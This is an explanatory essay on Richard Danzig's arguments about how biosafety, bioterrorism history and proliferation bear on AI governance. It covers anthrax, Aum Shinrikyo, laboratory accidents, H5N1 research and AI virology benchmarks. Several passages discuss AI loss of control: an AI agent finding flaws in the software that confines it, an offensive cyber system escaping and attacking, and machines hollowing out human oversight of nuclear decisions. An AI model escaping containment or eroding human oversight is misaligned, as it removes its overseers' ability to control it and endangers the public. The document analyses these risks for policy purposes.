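# Richard Danzig on what biosafety and bioweapons history teach about governing AI

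## Who is Richard Danzig, and what did he take from his work on biological weapons?

Richard Danzig is an American lawyer and former defence official who served as Under Secretary of the Navy from 1993 to 1997 and as Secretary of the Navy from 1998 to 2001. After leaving office he advised the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security on biological terrorism and wrote several papers about it. In the 2010s he turned to the weaknesses of computer networks and then to artificial intelligence (AI). By then he had been writing about biological weapons for some fifteen years. His 2018 report *Technology Roulette* argues that militaries racing to build new technologies should expect to lose control of them at times. Its cases include AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things.

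Biosafety means preventing accidental infection or release when people work with dangerous organisms. For example, a technician handling a flu sample wears gloves and works inside a ventilated cabinet. Biosecurity means preventing the theft, misuse or deliberate release of such organisms and of the knowledge to make them, for instance by locking the laboratory freezer and logging who opens it. Biodefence means preparing for a biological attack, as when a city stores antibiotics and rehearses handing them out. Dual-use research is done for good ends, but its results could also do harm. A study of how bacteria come to resist a drug helps doctors choose treatments, but it could also help someone who wanted to cause an infection that doctors cannot treat.

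Danzig's early papers are mostly about biodefence. They ask what a government should have ready once prevention has failed.

### Planning for a campaign

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to US senators and news organisations. Eleven people contracted the inhaled form of the disease and five died. In *Catastrophic Bioterrorism*, a paper for the National Defense University, Danzig (2003) argued that these letters exposed a worse weakness than the attacks of 11 September. The hijackings were hard to repeat because they used up trained pilots who were willing to die and depended on surprise. Within hours, passengers on the fourth aircraft had fought back and the government had grounded the airlines. But a group that has learned to make a small quantity of weaponised anthrax can make more. Its victims begin to fill hospitals a day or so after the release,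 by which time the attacker may be in another city. Danzig called this ability to strike again "reload", and his first recommendation was therefore to "plan to defend against a campaign, not just an attack."

US planning relied on local police and hospitals, but on that assumption, every other city would want to keep its own vaccines and drugs after one attack. Danzig therefore wanted a standing federal team of 50 to 100 experts, trained in advance and large enough to work in relays. He had in mind the British officials who fought foot and mouth disease in 2001 and exhausted themselves by running a months-long emergency as if it were a short one.

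He also thought that the many professions involved lacked a common picture of the problem, so he proposed four planning cases: anthrax released into the air, smallpox released into the air, botulinum toxin in cold drinks, and foot-and-mouth disease among livestock. Agencies would test every purchase against these cases. Air sensors show how the method works. Suppose a city's sensors take one reading an hour and err 1 per cent of the time, and an attack lasts five hours in a year of 8,760 hours. The sensors will almost certainly catch the attack, but they will also raise about 88 false alarms during the other 8,755 hours. Any given alarm therefore has roughly a one-in-nineteen chance of being real. If each alarm sets off an evacuation, people will soon ignore them all. Danzig complained that laboratories were building detectors because the technology allowed it, and that nobody had specified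 what a city needed from them.

Danzig had become more critical by the time of *Preparing for Catastrophic Bioterrorism* (2008), which had circulated inside government since early 2006. He called the national programme "an agglomeration of tactics presented as a strategy". He wrote that agencies did not work together, officials had not engaged the public or private industry, and no forum existed for settling disputes and assigning responsibility. He wanted the government to identify the characteristics of bioterrorism that endanger national security and build its programme around them. Instead, he wrote, bureaucratic rivalry and contractors' interests strongly influenced where the money went.

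In *A Policymaker's Guide to Bioterrorism and What to Do About It*, Danzig (2009) explained those characteristics by comparing biological weapons with nuclear ones. A state that wants a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is scarce and closely watched, and must build large plants and run tests that others can detect. Pathogens exist in nature and in laboratories worldwide, they reproduce, and the equipment for growing them is common in legitimate industry. Attribution, finding out who caused an event and whether it was deliberate, is also much harder. The FBI took about seven years to settle on a culprit for the 2001 anthrax letters, and succeeded only because he had handed over matching samples under subpoena. Danzig concluded that controls on material can reduce bioterrorism but not stop it, and that threats of retaliation will deter few attackers.

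Danzig thought most terrorist groups would stay with explosives, which they know and trust. But he also thought that terrorists imitate success, as they had with hijacking, and he judged the eventual arrival of bioterrorism "more likely than not". He declined to give a date, which makes the forecast hard to test. No campaign of the kind he described is publicly known to have happened since. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, has objected to the narrow focus on technology, vulnerabilities and worst cases that is common in the field, arguing that it can lose touch with reality and lead to poor policy.

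Danzig's claim in the 2003 paper that developing a strain of anthrax resistant to antibiotics "is quite easy" drew a more specific challenge. In the same paper, he urged the government to develop a third kind of treatment alongside vaccines and antibiotics. One candidate was an antitoxin, a drug that neutralises the poison the bacteria produce. In a Los Angeles Times investigation, *Anthrax drug brings $334 million to Pentagon advisor's biotech firm*, Willman (2013) reported that from 2001 to 2012 Danzig sat on the board of a company developing an antitoxin and received at least $1,054,255 from it. The government bought $334 million worth of the drug. Danzig had disclosed the tie in a footnote to the 2003 paper, and he told the newspaper that he saw no conflict and had never lobbied for the purchase. But Willman found the disclosure in only one of seven papers, and several officials whom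 Danzig had advised said they had not known about the tie.

The anthrax geneticist Paul Keim disagreed with Danzig, telling the newspaper that making such a strain was beyond "even someone with graduate training" and that resistance usually leaves the germ less stable and less virulent. Danzig had conceded that last possibility in another footnote. His board seat is a good reason to check his estimates of what attackers can easily do against the judgement of people who have worked with the organisms. It does not refute the case for a third treatment, and the 2003 paper named two other types of drug that could serve.

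### Expecting to be wrong

The four planning cases were guesses about what attackers would do. Danzig knew this in 2003, and proposed a "Case 5 Committee" of scientists and intelligence officers to review the list at least twice a year. By 2009 he no longer believed a list could keep up with attackers. A new drug or vaccine takes about a decade to develop, and an attacker can see what the government is stockpiling and choose something else. Danzig compared the plan to hold half a billion doses against named diseases to strengthening the forts of the Maginot Line, the French border defences that the German army went around in 1940.

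*Driving in the Dark* (2011), which he wrote with support from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, extends the point to all defence planning. He argues that forecasts of situations years or decades away will probably prove wrong, however credible they look now. His evidence includes a study in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock put more than 27,000 questions about political and economic events to 284 experts over fifteen years, and found few signs that expertise improved forecasts. He also notes that American planners in 1990 did not foresee the break-up of the Soviet Union, Japan's long stagnation or the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq.

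Danzig argues that better methods would not fully fix the forecasters' bad record. He draws on Hugh Courtney, a McKinsey consultant who sorted uncertainty into four levels: one clear future, a short list of outcomes, a range of outcomes, and a situation in which nobody can put bounds on what may happen. A weapon that will serve for decades belongs partly at the fourth level, because technology, politics and the nature of war will all change and affect one another. His example is the ballot paper in Palm Beach County, Florida, in the 2000 presidential election. Its poor design led about 2,000 people to vote for the wrong candidate, which lost Al Gore the state and the presidency. Gore would probably not have invaded Iraq, and no forecaster could have foreseen that a county official's page layout would help lead to that war.

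Danzig thinks that writing several scenarios instead of one helps planners test their ideas, but that the choice of scenarios remains arbitrary. He strongly criticizes the Cold War Pentagon for planning around a Soviet invasion of Europe and treating every other contingency as a "lesser included case". In 2003 he had himself used nearly the same phrase about plague to defend his own list of four scenarios.

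Danzig accepts that planners will keep forecasting, but he wants them to buy things that will still be useful when the forecast fails. He wants them to make decisions faster, leave some details open as long as possible, and use factories that can switch between products. He prefers the B-52 bomber, "essentially a flying box" that has carried weapons its designers never imagined, to the F-22 fighter, which does one job very well. He would build more equipment for a short life and replace it sooner. He would also start more programmes than the budget can sustain and cancel the weaker ones, accepting that critics will call this waste.

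His clearest example comes from biology. An air sensor recognises only the pathogens on its list, so an attacker could evade it by altering a pathogen or making a new one. Because every attacker still has to make people ill, Danzig suggests testing the blood of police officers and firefighters as they come off shift, which doesn't require guessing the pathogen in advance. The location records of their vehicles could then show where any unusual cluster of infections began.

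His main military example fits the thesis less well, because it supports faster decisions more than it supports pessimism about foresight. Roadside bombs caused between 50 and 80 per cent of American deaths in Iraq from mid-2005 to early 2008, and the Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for vehicles built to survive them. But the main types of bomb were apparent by 2004 or 2005, and a study that Danzig cites attributes the delay to military services that did not want the vehicles.

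### The anthrax vaccine and the wait for general AI

In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Danzig recalls meeting that sort of resistance himself in the 1990s, when he pressed the Joint Staff, the officers who support the heads of the US armed services, to take biological warfare more seriously. One result was that some troops were vaccinated against anthrax. Some of the staff objected that the vaccine had burdens and disadvantages, and preferred to wait for one that would counter every possible biological threat. Danzig brought in Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning biologist who had led Rockefeller University, to tell them that such a vaccine was "a fantasy".

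Danzig uses the story to criticise people who are waiting for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. He says defence officials justify doing little now by saying that AGI will change everything when it comes. He expects progress to stay "spiky", quick in some tasks and slow in others. In a 2025 paper for the RAND Corporation, he argues that AI can already help to attack or defend software, and that whoever moves first gains a temporary advantage. His co-host Teddy Collins, who had helped to write the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, told ChinaTalk that he had more often seen the opposite problem. Officials would agree that AI was a very big deal, then name one process that it might speed up by 30 per cent. Danzig saw this as part of the same problem.

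The vaccine's later history complicates the lesson. The Pentagon began a compulsory vaccination programme in 1998. Hundreds of service members refused the injections, many fearing side effects, and the military disciplined them, court-martialling some. In October 2004 a federal judge halted compulsory vaccination, ruling that the Food and Drug Administration had not followed the required procedure when it approved the vaccine for inhaled anthrax. The agency approved it again in 2005, and compulsory vaccination later resumed. AAAS's *Panel OKs Anthrax Shots for First Responders* (2008), a news item in *Science*, describes a course of six shots over 18 months, compulsory for personnel in risk areas overseas. Most experts thought the vaccine was safe, but some service members still disagreed.

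Lederberg was right about the science. Nobody has produced a vaccine against every agent, and an army that had waited for one would still be waiting. In 2003 Danzig told planners to prefer remedies that work against several agents at once "whenever multivalent approaches are available", but he objects to waiting for them when they are not. The officers who worried about the vaccine's burdens were also partly right. The programme ran into trouble over the troops' trust and the legality of the approval, which Lederberg's scientific expertise could not settle. Danzig wrote in 2008 that public acceptance was crucial to biodefence. Applied to AI, the episode supports adopting imperfect tools early only if users' confidence and legal authority are also secured early.

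The comparison with AGI is also imperfect, because nobody in the 1990s had a route to the universal vaccine, whereas AI companies are working towards general AI and Danzig does not call it impossible. His argument does not require it to be impossible. It assumes only that today's systems matter before anything more general arrives, and that an organisation which learns to use them now will be better placed when it does.

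### How the 2018 report came about

By 2017 Danzig had drafted a manuscript on the risks that advanced technology posed for the US government, including in biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on global catastrophic risks, recommended a $260,000 grant to the Center for a New American Security, the Washington think tank whose board he had chaired. The grant would let him revise and publish the manuscript, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. The foundation said it broadly shared his concerns, especially his belief that the national security community should spend more time on emergent risks and on accidents with increasingly sophisticated technology. It also thought his experience made him a particularly good person to explain this to the people he had worked with.

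The manuscript became *Technology Roulette*. In September 2018, Open Philanthropy made a second grant, of $400,352, so that Danzig could keep presenting the manuscript's ideas to US officials and take them to security leaders abroad, according to its notice of the award, *Center for a New American Security*. Danzig had a draft before the foundation funded his work, so the thesis was his own. The foundation chose to spread the thesis because it already agreed with much of it.

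## Why does Danzig put biotechnology and AI in the same class of risk?

Danzig groups AI with synthetic biology because he thinks people will lose control of both for much the same reasons. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), he accepts the US military's aim of keeping a technological lead over every potential adversary, but argues that "superiority is not synonymous with security" and that pursuing superiority can damage security.

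Danzig uses "loss of control" to mean any event in which a technology acts against its owner's intent. This includes accidents, such as a technician shipping live bacteria that she believes to be dead, and sabotage, such as an intruder tampering with the data from which an AI system learns. It also includes emergent effects, outcomes that nobody designed and that arise when complex systems interact. On 6 May 2010, for example, automated trading programs reacted to one another and to a large sell order. The Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour.

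### From superiority to accidents

Danzig argues first that biotechnology and AI are both complex, opaque, novel and interactive, and that technologies like this will produce accidents, emergent effects and sabotage. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which published his report, he expects these problems even when owners take considerable care.

The usual argument for a technological lead is that it deters enemies, but deterrence does nothing to prevent accidents. It works when a government chooses not to attack because it expects retaliation, whereas a technician who pricks her finger with a contaminated needle didn't choose to do so.

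Technological superiority may even make accidents more common. Rivals usually copy a new technology soon after it appears, and Danzig expects many of them to have lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets than the United States. Each new owner can have accidents, and its systems can interact with everyone else's. A pathogen or computer virus that one country releases by mistake can also reach the others. Danzig concludes that progress towards superiority will probably increase the risk of losing control.

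Danzig's point about deterrence holds for military retaliation but not for every kind of penalty. A laboratory that expects a fine for a leak has a reason to buy better equipment. But penalties also give people a reason to hide leaks. *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a review of the field by Williams, Lewis and colleagues, gives concealment as one reason the history of laboratory accidents is so incomplete.

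### How well the four properties fit

Danzig's summary of the argument lists the four properties but doesn't apply them to either technology. They fit AI better than they fit an engineered pathogen.

Both are opaque, because knowing their parts isn't enough to predict their behaviour. A biologist can read all of the roughly 13,500 letters in an influenza genome, and a developer can print out every number in an AI model. Neither can reliably predict from this what the virus will do in a city or how the model will handle an unanticipated request. Klotz (2019) discusses laboratories that altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. He notes in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* that nobody knows how deadly or transmissible such viruses would be in people.

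AI developers can do more about this opacity than virologists can. A developer can run a model millions of times before releasing it, whereas nobody can test an engineered virus on a human population. Testing produces evidence about the model's behaviour, but it doesn't remove the opacity, because users will put the model in situations that the testers did not think of.

A virus is also fairly simple. Most of the complexity lies in the immune systems, households and airports it passes through. A large AI model, with its billions of adjustable numbers, is itself complex, and so is the world in which it operates.

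The comparison based on novelty is weaker for biology, because the best-known laboratory accidents involved anthrax, smallpox and other organisms that scientists had handled for decades. These accidents support Danzig's view that well-run institutions lose control of dangerous things, but offer little evidence about how much novelty adds to the risk. A new pathogen would still be dangerous because nobody would be immune to it and doctors might have no treatment. In AI, novelty is constant because companies replace their models every few months, so users rarely build up long experience with any one of them.

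Both technologies interact with their surroundings, but a virus does so by copying itself. Once it is spreading, it needs no further help, and nobody can update it. An AI system needs computers to run on, and its owner can often update it or switch it off. But AI may be harder to contain in one respect, because an AI agent may be able to find flaws in the software that confines it, while a virus can't look for ways out of a lab.

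Danzig later widened the class. In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), he argues that opacity and the risk of losing control are familiar features of markets and bureaucracies too. People accept both in a stock market, and he remarks that if markets were predictable, "we wouldn't need them." He worries more about AI's speed, because societies learned to control markets and bureaucracies over centuries and he thinks AI will allow much less time. The four properties are therefore not enough to identify the dangerous technologies, since how quickly a technology arrives and how much harm one failure can do also matter.

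### The laboratory record

In the summary of *Technology Roulette*, Danzig cites experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems. He doesn't name a laboratory accident there, and in his 2025 interview he mentions "a lab escape" without giving an example. The cases that test his claim as it applies to biology come from other writers.

The deadliest accident with a well-established laboratory origin happened in 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg, when anthrax escaped from a military research facility. Williams and colleagues count at least 68 deaths, while a Hoover Institution paper gives 66. The cause was a fault in the exhaust system of a spray dryer, a machine that turns liquid into powder.

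The cause of the 1977 influenza pandemic is less certain. The strain had circulated in the 1950s. Flu viruses mutate constantly as they pass from person to person, so a strain that returns almost unchanged after twenty years was probably stored in a freezer. Williams and colleagues give the leading explanations as a laboratory accident and an escape from a vaccine trial, which are still disputed. Either would be a human mistake, but an escape from a vaccine trial would have happened outside a laboratory's containment.

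In 2014, decades-old vials of live smallpox virus turned up at the Food and Drug Administration. Since smallpox was eradicated in 1980, only one American and one Russian laboratory are supposed to hold the virus. Gronvall (2017), in *A Biosafety Agenda to Spur Biotechnology Development and Prevent Accidents*, describes the find as a sign of poor inventory management. In 2015 it emerged that the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground had been shipping live anthrax to laboratories not registered to work with it. Dugway had irradiated the spores to kill them, but some survived. Klotz cites government auditors, who found that the samples had gone to almost 200 laboratories over 12 years. Neither episode caused a known infection.

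Klotz also analysed 749 incidents that US laboratories working with especially dangerous agents reported to the federal government from 2009 to 2015. He attributed 594 of them, or 79.3 per cent, to human error, such as needle pricks, spills, animal bites and skipped procedures. In a separate set of 128 reports to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), covering 2004 to 2017, the share was 67.2 per cent. These shares depend on how one classifies the cases. Klotz counts problems with protective equipment as human error, for instance, though a glove may simply be faulty. The incidents were potential exposures, and several more things would have to happen before one caused an outbreak.

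Klotz worries most about workers who catch an infection without noticing and carry it home, because filters and sealed walls cannot stop them. The NIH reports included eleven laboratory infections, and in eight, neither the worker nor the institution knew how it had happened.

Williams and colleagues warn that the known cases are a skewed sample. Mild infections may escape notice, and large outbreaks are hard to trace and give the people responsible a strong reason to lie. Most recorded cases are therefore of middling severity and come from the more open countries. Enough of the record is reliable to show that capable institutions lose control of pathogens, but it cannot show how often they do.

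### Why the number of laboratories matters

The total risk can rise as a technology spreads. Suppose, using illustrative figures that are not Danzig's, that each laboratory independently has a 0.2 per cent chance of a release in any year. The chance that ten laboratories all get through the year without a release is 0.998 to the tenth power, or about 98 per cent. That leaves about a 2 per cent chance of at least one release.

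With 100 such laboratories, the chance of a release rises to about 18 per cent a year. If ten keep to the original standard and the other 90 each have a 1 per cent annual chance of a release, the total rises to about 60 per cent. Making the original ten perfectly safe would then lower the total by less than one percentage point. Almost all the risk comes from the newcomers, which helps to explain why Danzig wants the United States to work on safety with its opponents.

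The 0.2 per cent figure is close to a real estimate. Klotz puts the chance of a release at about 20 per cent if ten laboratories work on airborne bird flu for ten years, or roughly 0.22 per cent per laboratory per year. But he adds that the NIH reports, a second set from the same country, imply a figure five to ten times higher. This gap supports Danzig's warning that "we cannot reliably estimate the resulting risks". Williams and colleagues likewise call the published assessments of biological risk "extremely tentative".

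Danzig nevertheless expects the risk to grow. He can be right about this without knowing how large the risk is now, but only if the number of sites grows faster than safety at each site improves. A hundred laboratories, each with a risk of 0.02 per cent, present the same total risk as ten at 0.2 per cent. In commercial aviation, one of Danzig's own comparisons, fatal crashes have become rarer since the 1970s even though traffic has multiplied. But airlines had public investigations after each crash and learned from one another's failures. Militaries tend to keep their failures secret, which supports Danzig's pessimism.

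The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful. Dugway sent live spores to almost 200 places because of one faulty procedure. Copies of an AI model share flaws, so a single fault could appear wherever people use that model. For a given average failure rate, shared faults concentrate failures in fewer but worse years.

### Accident or attack?

In his interview with ChinaTalk, Danzig extended the comparison to cyberattacks. He imagined that the United States and its opponents had all developed AI systems for attacking software, and that one of these systems suddenly attacked. The victim would not know whether an opponent had ordered the attack or the system had gone wrong, a possibility he compared to a laboratory escape. Danzig worried about how people would respond.

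A victim who mistakes an accident for an attack may start a war, while the opposite mistake invites another attack. The system's owner could explain that it had escaped, but a real attacker would say the same thing. To prove the escape was an accident, the owner might have to show a rival how a secret weapon works.

Cyber weapons have already spread beyond their targets. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel. Its makers aimed it at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, but it also infected computers in many other countries.

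Sverdlovsk shows how long a dispute over an outbreak's cause can last. The National Security Archive dates the first press reports to October 1979, in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, the US government blamed a weapons facility, and they argued about it throughout the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the accident and let in foreign investigators. But according to The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak Russia Didn't Want the World Discovering*, some Russian officials still blame tainted meat. *Biological Subversive Activity in the Urals* (Petrov, Supotnitskiy and Ve, 2001) went further, claiming that the deaths came from a foreign attack with anthrax strains from South Africa and North America.

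Nobody retaliated over Sverdlovsk, because the victims lived in the country that had made the spores. Danzig's case is more dangerous in that respect, since the harm falls on a rival, who may have only hours to decide how to respond. Investigators of a cyberattack have some advantages, such as being able to copy the hostile code and compare it with earlier samples. But even when they can tell whose code it is, they may not learn what its owner intended, because a spy's intrusion can look much like preparation for an attack.

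Some of Danzig's own advice could make this problem worse. He told ChinaTalk that a country that moves first can "embed some exploits in the opponents' software systems" and so deter them from attacking. This hidden code could misfire or spread, and Danzig himself argued in 2018 that deterrence does not prevent accidents. An opponent who found the code would also have little reason to believe it was only a deterrent.

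### Humans in the loop

A common proposal for preventing such disasters is to keep people in charge of important decisions. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on AI and nuclear weapons, distinguishes a human "in the loop", whose approval the system needs before it acts, from a human "on the loop", who supervises it. Danzig wrote in 2018 that keeping humans in the loop appeared to be "of little and declining benefit".

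He explained this view to ChinaTalk with the example of a president who has about 30 minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons in response to an incoming attack. Satellites have detected something, using technology the president probably does not understand, and computer models have turned the signals into a report, but nobody has seen a missile. The machines may have largely shaped the decision before the president makes it.

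*A Stable Nuclear Future?* supports this by describing two further problems. People tend to defer to an automated system even when they have the authority to overrule it (automation bias), and they lose the skills they would need to take over. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* asks whether an operator has meaningful control when he approves a targeting decision whose reasoning he cannot understand.

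People caused most of the laboratory incidents, but incident reports leave out the failures that people noticed and prevented. The figures therefore cannot show that laboratories would be safer with fewer people in them, so they add no support to Danzig's argument.

The best reply to Danzig is that human judgement has already mattered a great deal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that sufficient human control was necessary to avoid a worldwide nuclear war, and that it is worth some loss of efficiency. In September 1983, for example, the Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more. Danzig grants that a president could use the same kind of judgement by asking whether anyone would plausibly attack at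 that moment.

The Soviet officer could do this because he knew something that the machine's report did not reflect, had a few minutes to think and was willing to distrust it. Without those conditions, a person in the loop does little more than approve the machine's recommendation. Faster and more opaque systems will make those conditions harder to meet, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) acknowledges that AI can make meaningful oversight impractical. But governments decide how fast their weapons must act and what information reaches the person in charge, so they are partly responsible for preventing the decline that Danzig describes. The paper also warns them against bringing AI into decisions about war simply because a rival might be doing so.

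## What does bioweapons history say about who obtains dangerous capabilities?

Danzig expects other countries to catch up quickly with whatever the United States invents. In the CNAS summary of *Technology Roulette*, he writes that proliferation, the spread of a capability from its first developers to others, "almost invariably closely follows technological innovation". He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the first mover's advantage in cybersecurity is "significant but perishable", because a country must patch its systems or attack before its rivals are armed. He named the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi as fast followers.

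Danzig gave no figure for how long such a lead lasts, but Raschka (2026) has since measured it for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model first reached 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it widens daily until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 came out 71 days behind the leaders, and DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days behind.

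The lag is longer in cybersecurity, the field Danzig was discussing. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements, the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI also found that an open-weight model, free to download, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. This is close to the race Danzig describes.

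All these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a developer's real lead could be longer.

Danzig's claim holds up well for AI but is too strong as a general rule. More than eighty years after the first nuclear test, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, partly because the material needed to make them is so scarce. Biological weapons are a harder case for his claim. They lack that obstacle, as he pointed out in 2009, so by his reasoning many terrorist groups should have had them by now. But Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, counts only two known attempts by anyone other than a state to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon. One was the 2001 anthrax letters, and the other was by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose failure Danzig spent several years investigating.

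### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalypse was coming. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won almost no votes. Asahara then decided to bring about the apocalypse.

In 1990 the cult sprayed what it believed to be botulinum toxin near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and other targets. In 1993 it tried anthrax. Neither effort appears to have harmed anyone, and the authorities did not notice the 1990 attacks. The cult then released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Those attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

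Japanese investigators concentrated on Aum Shinrikyo's chemical programme because it had caused the deaths, and apparently nobody had questioned the cult's members closely about the biological one. Danzig's team, which included a specialist in insider threats, two scientists and two Japanese colleagues, interviewed and corresponded with former leaders about it, some of them on death row. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) published the results through CNAS in *Aum Shinrikyo* and added new analysis in a second edition (2012).

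The cult had money and was willing to spend it. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had studied veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level, but he was trying to work with bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when he presented the study, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He contrasted this with chemical weapons, where he said a person with the right training can follow the recipe.

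The "feel" that Endo lacked is an example of tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. A cookbook can tell a baker to knead dough until it is ready, but she learns what ready feels like by handling it or from another baker. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, thinks the Aum case shows how much tacit knowledge matters for living organisms, and that it matters less for chemicals.

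The cult's organisation added to its difficulties. About a dozen people close to Asahara carried out the crimes themselves, and senior leaders drove the trucks. This kept the secret among a few people, but the same leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please him. The cult sprayed its supposed toxin despite clear evidence that it did not work. Test animals showed no ill effects, and a member who fell into a vat of it nearly drowned but did not fall sick.

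Secrecy also hindered Aum's weapons programmes. The cult would not order organisms from legitimate collections because it feared someone would trace the purchase. When police arrested three leaders over a land fraud in late 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, although the police knew nothing about them. The biological work did not resume until 1992. CNAS calls the Japanese police "remarkably lax", but even their occasional attention stopped the programmes several times. A group in hiding also has trouble acquiring tacit knowledge, since it can't apprentice its members to an expert without explaining why.

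But Aum's chemists worked for the same leader, under the same secrecy, and they succeeded. Bad organisation and paranoia therefore cannot fully explain why the biologists failed, and the difference in skill must explain much of it. It is less clear that biology was itself the harder subject, because Aum's chief chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry and was working in his own field, while Endo was working outside his. A cult with an experienced bacteriologist might have done better with biological weapons.

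Bleek similarly attributes Aum's troubles as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and he warns against generalising from one very odd group. The testimony is also limited because it came from convicted men recalling events from about fifteen years earlier. Japan executed Asahara and twelve followers in 2018, so nobody can question them further.

Danzig did not find the failure reassuring. He was struck that the cult kept returning to biological weapons after each disappointment. He and his co-authors compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty and some are loaded. CNAS (2011) quoted that passage when it announced the study, and the title of Danzig's 2018 report uses the same image. Asahara concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

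The study is hard to reconcile with Danzig's 2003 remark about how easily attackers could develop resistant anthrax. Aum had millions of dollars and a trained virologist, yet it apparently never had a working organism. Danzig's rule about proliferation therefore needs a qualification, because skills spread more slowly than things people can copy. The lag in AI is a matter of months because a model's weights are a file, which people can copy.

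### The H5N1 dispute

Unlike Aum, which had to seek its knowledge in secret, most biologists publish theirs. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Few people had caught H5N1, but more than half of the people with confirmed infections had died. The researchers wanted to know whether the virus could become a pandemic strain and which mutations would be warning signs. The US National Institutes of Health funded the work.

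Because this was dual-use research, the federal government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended in December 2011 that the journals omit the details needed to repeat the experiments. Many virologists objected. Health officials in countries with infected poultry needed the details most, and nobody had a workable system for sending them only to those officials. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The journals published both papers in full within months.

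A methods section is of little use to someone without the tacit knowledge that comes from handling viruses, which favours publication. But it may be of great use to a trained virologist with bad intentions. Trained scientists do sometimes have such intentions. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory. The papers also showed that the work was possible, and no later decision could withdraw that knowledge.

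The US government has changed its oversight repeatedly since then. It introduced a review policy for dual-use research in 2012, stopped funding some experiments that make pathogens more dangerous in 2014, and resumed that funding in 2017 under a new review process. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that could make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the broader policy. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy, so the suspension took effect well before the rules meant to set out how such research could continue.

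Throughout this period, the government has exerted control mainly through its funding. An institution that breaks the 2025 order can lose federal research funds for up to five years, a serious threat to a university but not to a group like Aum. The order did call for a strategy, due within 180 days, to cover research that isn't federally funded.

### Could AI supply what Aum lacked?

Danzig has said little about this. In the ChinaTalk interview, he mentions biological attacks that draw on AI's knowledge only as something the companies already worry about, and complains that they neglect national security more broadly. The evidence comes from other people, who usually ask how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something compared with the tools that person already had, which is called uplift.

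AI models now outscore human experts on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in laboratory work, and by 2025 the leading model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on it, even on questions in their own specialities (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new AI model, reports that 13 models scored between 48.3 and 61 per cent on a related test of work with human pathogens, against 31 per cent for human experts.

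The experts scored low partly because the test's format is strict. Each question lists several statements, and a person must pick out every correct one to get any credit. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues for help, although scientists in real laboratories solve many problems that way.

Open-weight models have these abilities too. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's account of two models it released for download, reports that both beat the average human score of 40 per cent on 350 virology troubleshooting questions. On a test of finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol, they did worse than the median scientist. Open models have improved a great deal since the card came out in August 2025.

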